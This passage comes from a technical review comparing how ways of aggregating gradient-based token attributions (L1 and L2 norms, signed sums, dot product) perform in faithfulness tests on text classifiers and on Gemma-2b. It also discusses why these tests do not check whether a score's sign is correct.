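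Multiplying the gradient by the embedding made a larger difference than the choice of aggregation. The dot product, which is the signed sum of that product, was 10 to 12 points more accurate than the L2 norm. It also improved on the signed sum of the gradient alone, and because both methods use a signed sum, that improvement came from changing the vector. Comparing only the dot product and the L2 norm would have made signed sums look better than norms.

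In an example document without sepsis, the dot product gave positive scores to "negative" and "infection" in the phrase "negative for infection", which fits the rule. The signed sum of the gradient often gave the same words the opposite sign, so its signs did not reliably indicate direction.

The known answer is less certain here than in the test with planted tokens. The classifiers for these three rows were right on 92% to 96% of documents, so they had not learned the rule perfectly. They also didn't need every relevant word, because two signs of inflammation are enough for a positive diagnosis. A scoring method could therefore lose points for correctly giving a low score to a relevant word that the classifier didn't use. Sushil and colleagues did not test the L1 norm.

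### L1 against L2 on Gemma

The models in those four studies are text classifiers that are small and old by current standards. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested Gemma-2b, a language model that predicts the next token. They used one version trained further for each classification task and another trained to follow instructions in general.

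All their scores measure how much each token led the model to prefer its answer to the runner-up, following the contrastive method of Yin and Neubig. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and asked a second language model to fill the gaps so that the text would fit the runner-up. If Gemma's answer didn't change, they masked 20%, and continued in steps up to 50%. A method that finds the decisive tokens should need fewer replacements, so a lower percentage is better.

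Using a second model to fill the gaps matters because ordinary masking produces abnormal texts. When tokens were chosen by the L1 norm and replaced with a symbol for an unknown word, 97.5% of film-review sentences were abnormal for the instruction-following version of Gemma. When a model filled the gaps instead, 1.4% to 8.3% were abnormal, depending on which of three models was used. For the version of Gemma trained on the task, all replacement methods produced few abnormal texts.

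These are average percentages of masked tokens over three datasets and the three models that filled the gaps:

| Score | Gemma trained for the task | Gemma trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 36.3 | 42.9 |
| Gradient times input, signed sum | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| Random order | 44.3 | 44.5 |

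The L1 and L2 norms differed by at most 1.9 percentage points in the 18 individual comparisons. The largest gap was on full film reviews, where the L1 norm needed 29.1% of the tokens and the L2 norm 31.0%. Each comparison used 200 texts, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Gradient norms clearly beat gradient times input on film reviews, but not on news articles, for the version trained on the task. Every method performed close to random for the instruction-following version. On news articles, both norms did slightly worse than random order with each of the three writing models. The choice of norm matters little if no score reliably identifies the decisive tokens.

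The table can't show whether dropping signs helped the norms, because gradient times input is also a different vector from the one the norms use. A signed sum should do better in this test, since masking a token that already favours the runner-up wastes part of the budget. It didn't do better overall, perhaps because its signs were often wrong or because few tokens favoured the runner-up.

### No credit for the right sign

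Most of these tests reward a method for finding relevant tokens without checking whether those tokens raise or lower the output. The planted tokens always support the label they determine, so a method that ranks them first gets full marks even if its scores don't show whether "#1" counts for or against label 1. Human highlights likewise mark which words matter, and the translation test compares only the order of the words.

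A signed score can do worse than a norm here even if it contains just as much information. Suppose one method gives the decisive token a score of −8 and every other token a score near zero. That token comes last when the scores are sorted from highest to lowest. A norm turns the −8 into 8, which puts the token first. A wrong sign therefore does a lot of damage to the signed ranking, while a correct sign gives it no advantage over the norm, which puts the token first in both cases.

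Sorting by the absolute value of the signed sum would remove this disadvantage. The sum would then differ from a norm only because positive and negative values within each vector cancel. Of these studies, only Sushil and colleagues report such a comparison, and they found the smallest gap.

A test of direction would need tokens with known and opposite effects in the same text. For instance, one could train a classifier on texts with planted tokens that add fixed amounts to a total or subtract them from it, with the total deciding the label. Each method would then be scored on whether it correctly identifies which tokens raised the total and which lowered it. A norm doesn't indicate direction, so guesses based on it would be right about half the time if both kinds of token were equally common.

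Bastings and colleagues tested a variant in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, meaning that the shortcut supported one answer and the rest of the review supported the other. They report very similar results, so the opposing words did not make the shortcut tokens rank lower. But they still measured only whether the methods found those tokens.

The studies also leave out several aggregations. They tested the L1 norm only on the plain gradient. For gradient times input, they tested the signed sum, the signed mean and the L2 norm. None of them tested the maximum norm. *NormXLogit* used the L1 norm for gradient times input, but it reports no other aggregation of the same vectors.

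Gemma-2b is the largest model that any of the five studies explained. Its results suggest that L1 and L2 are nearly equal for a language model that predicts the next token, as they are for BERT. The good performance of gradient norms did not carry over to the instruction-following version, which is closer to the assistants people use today.
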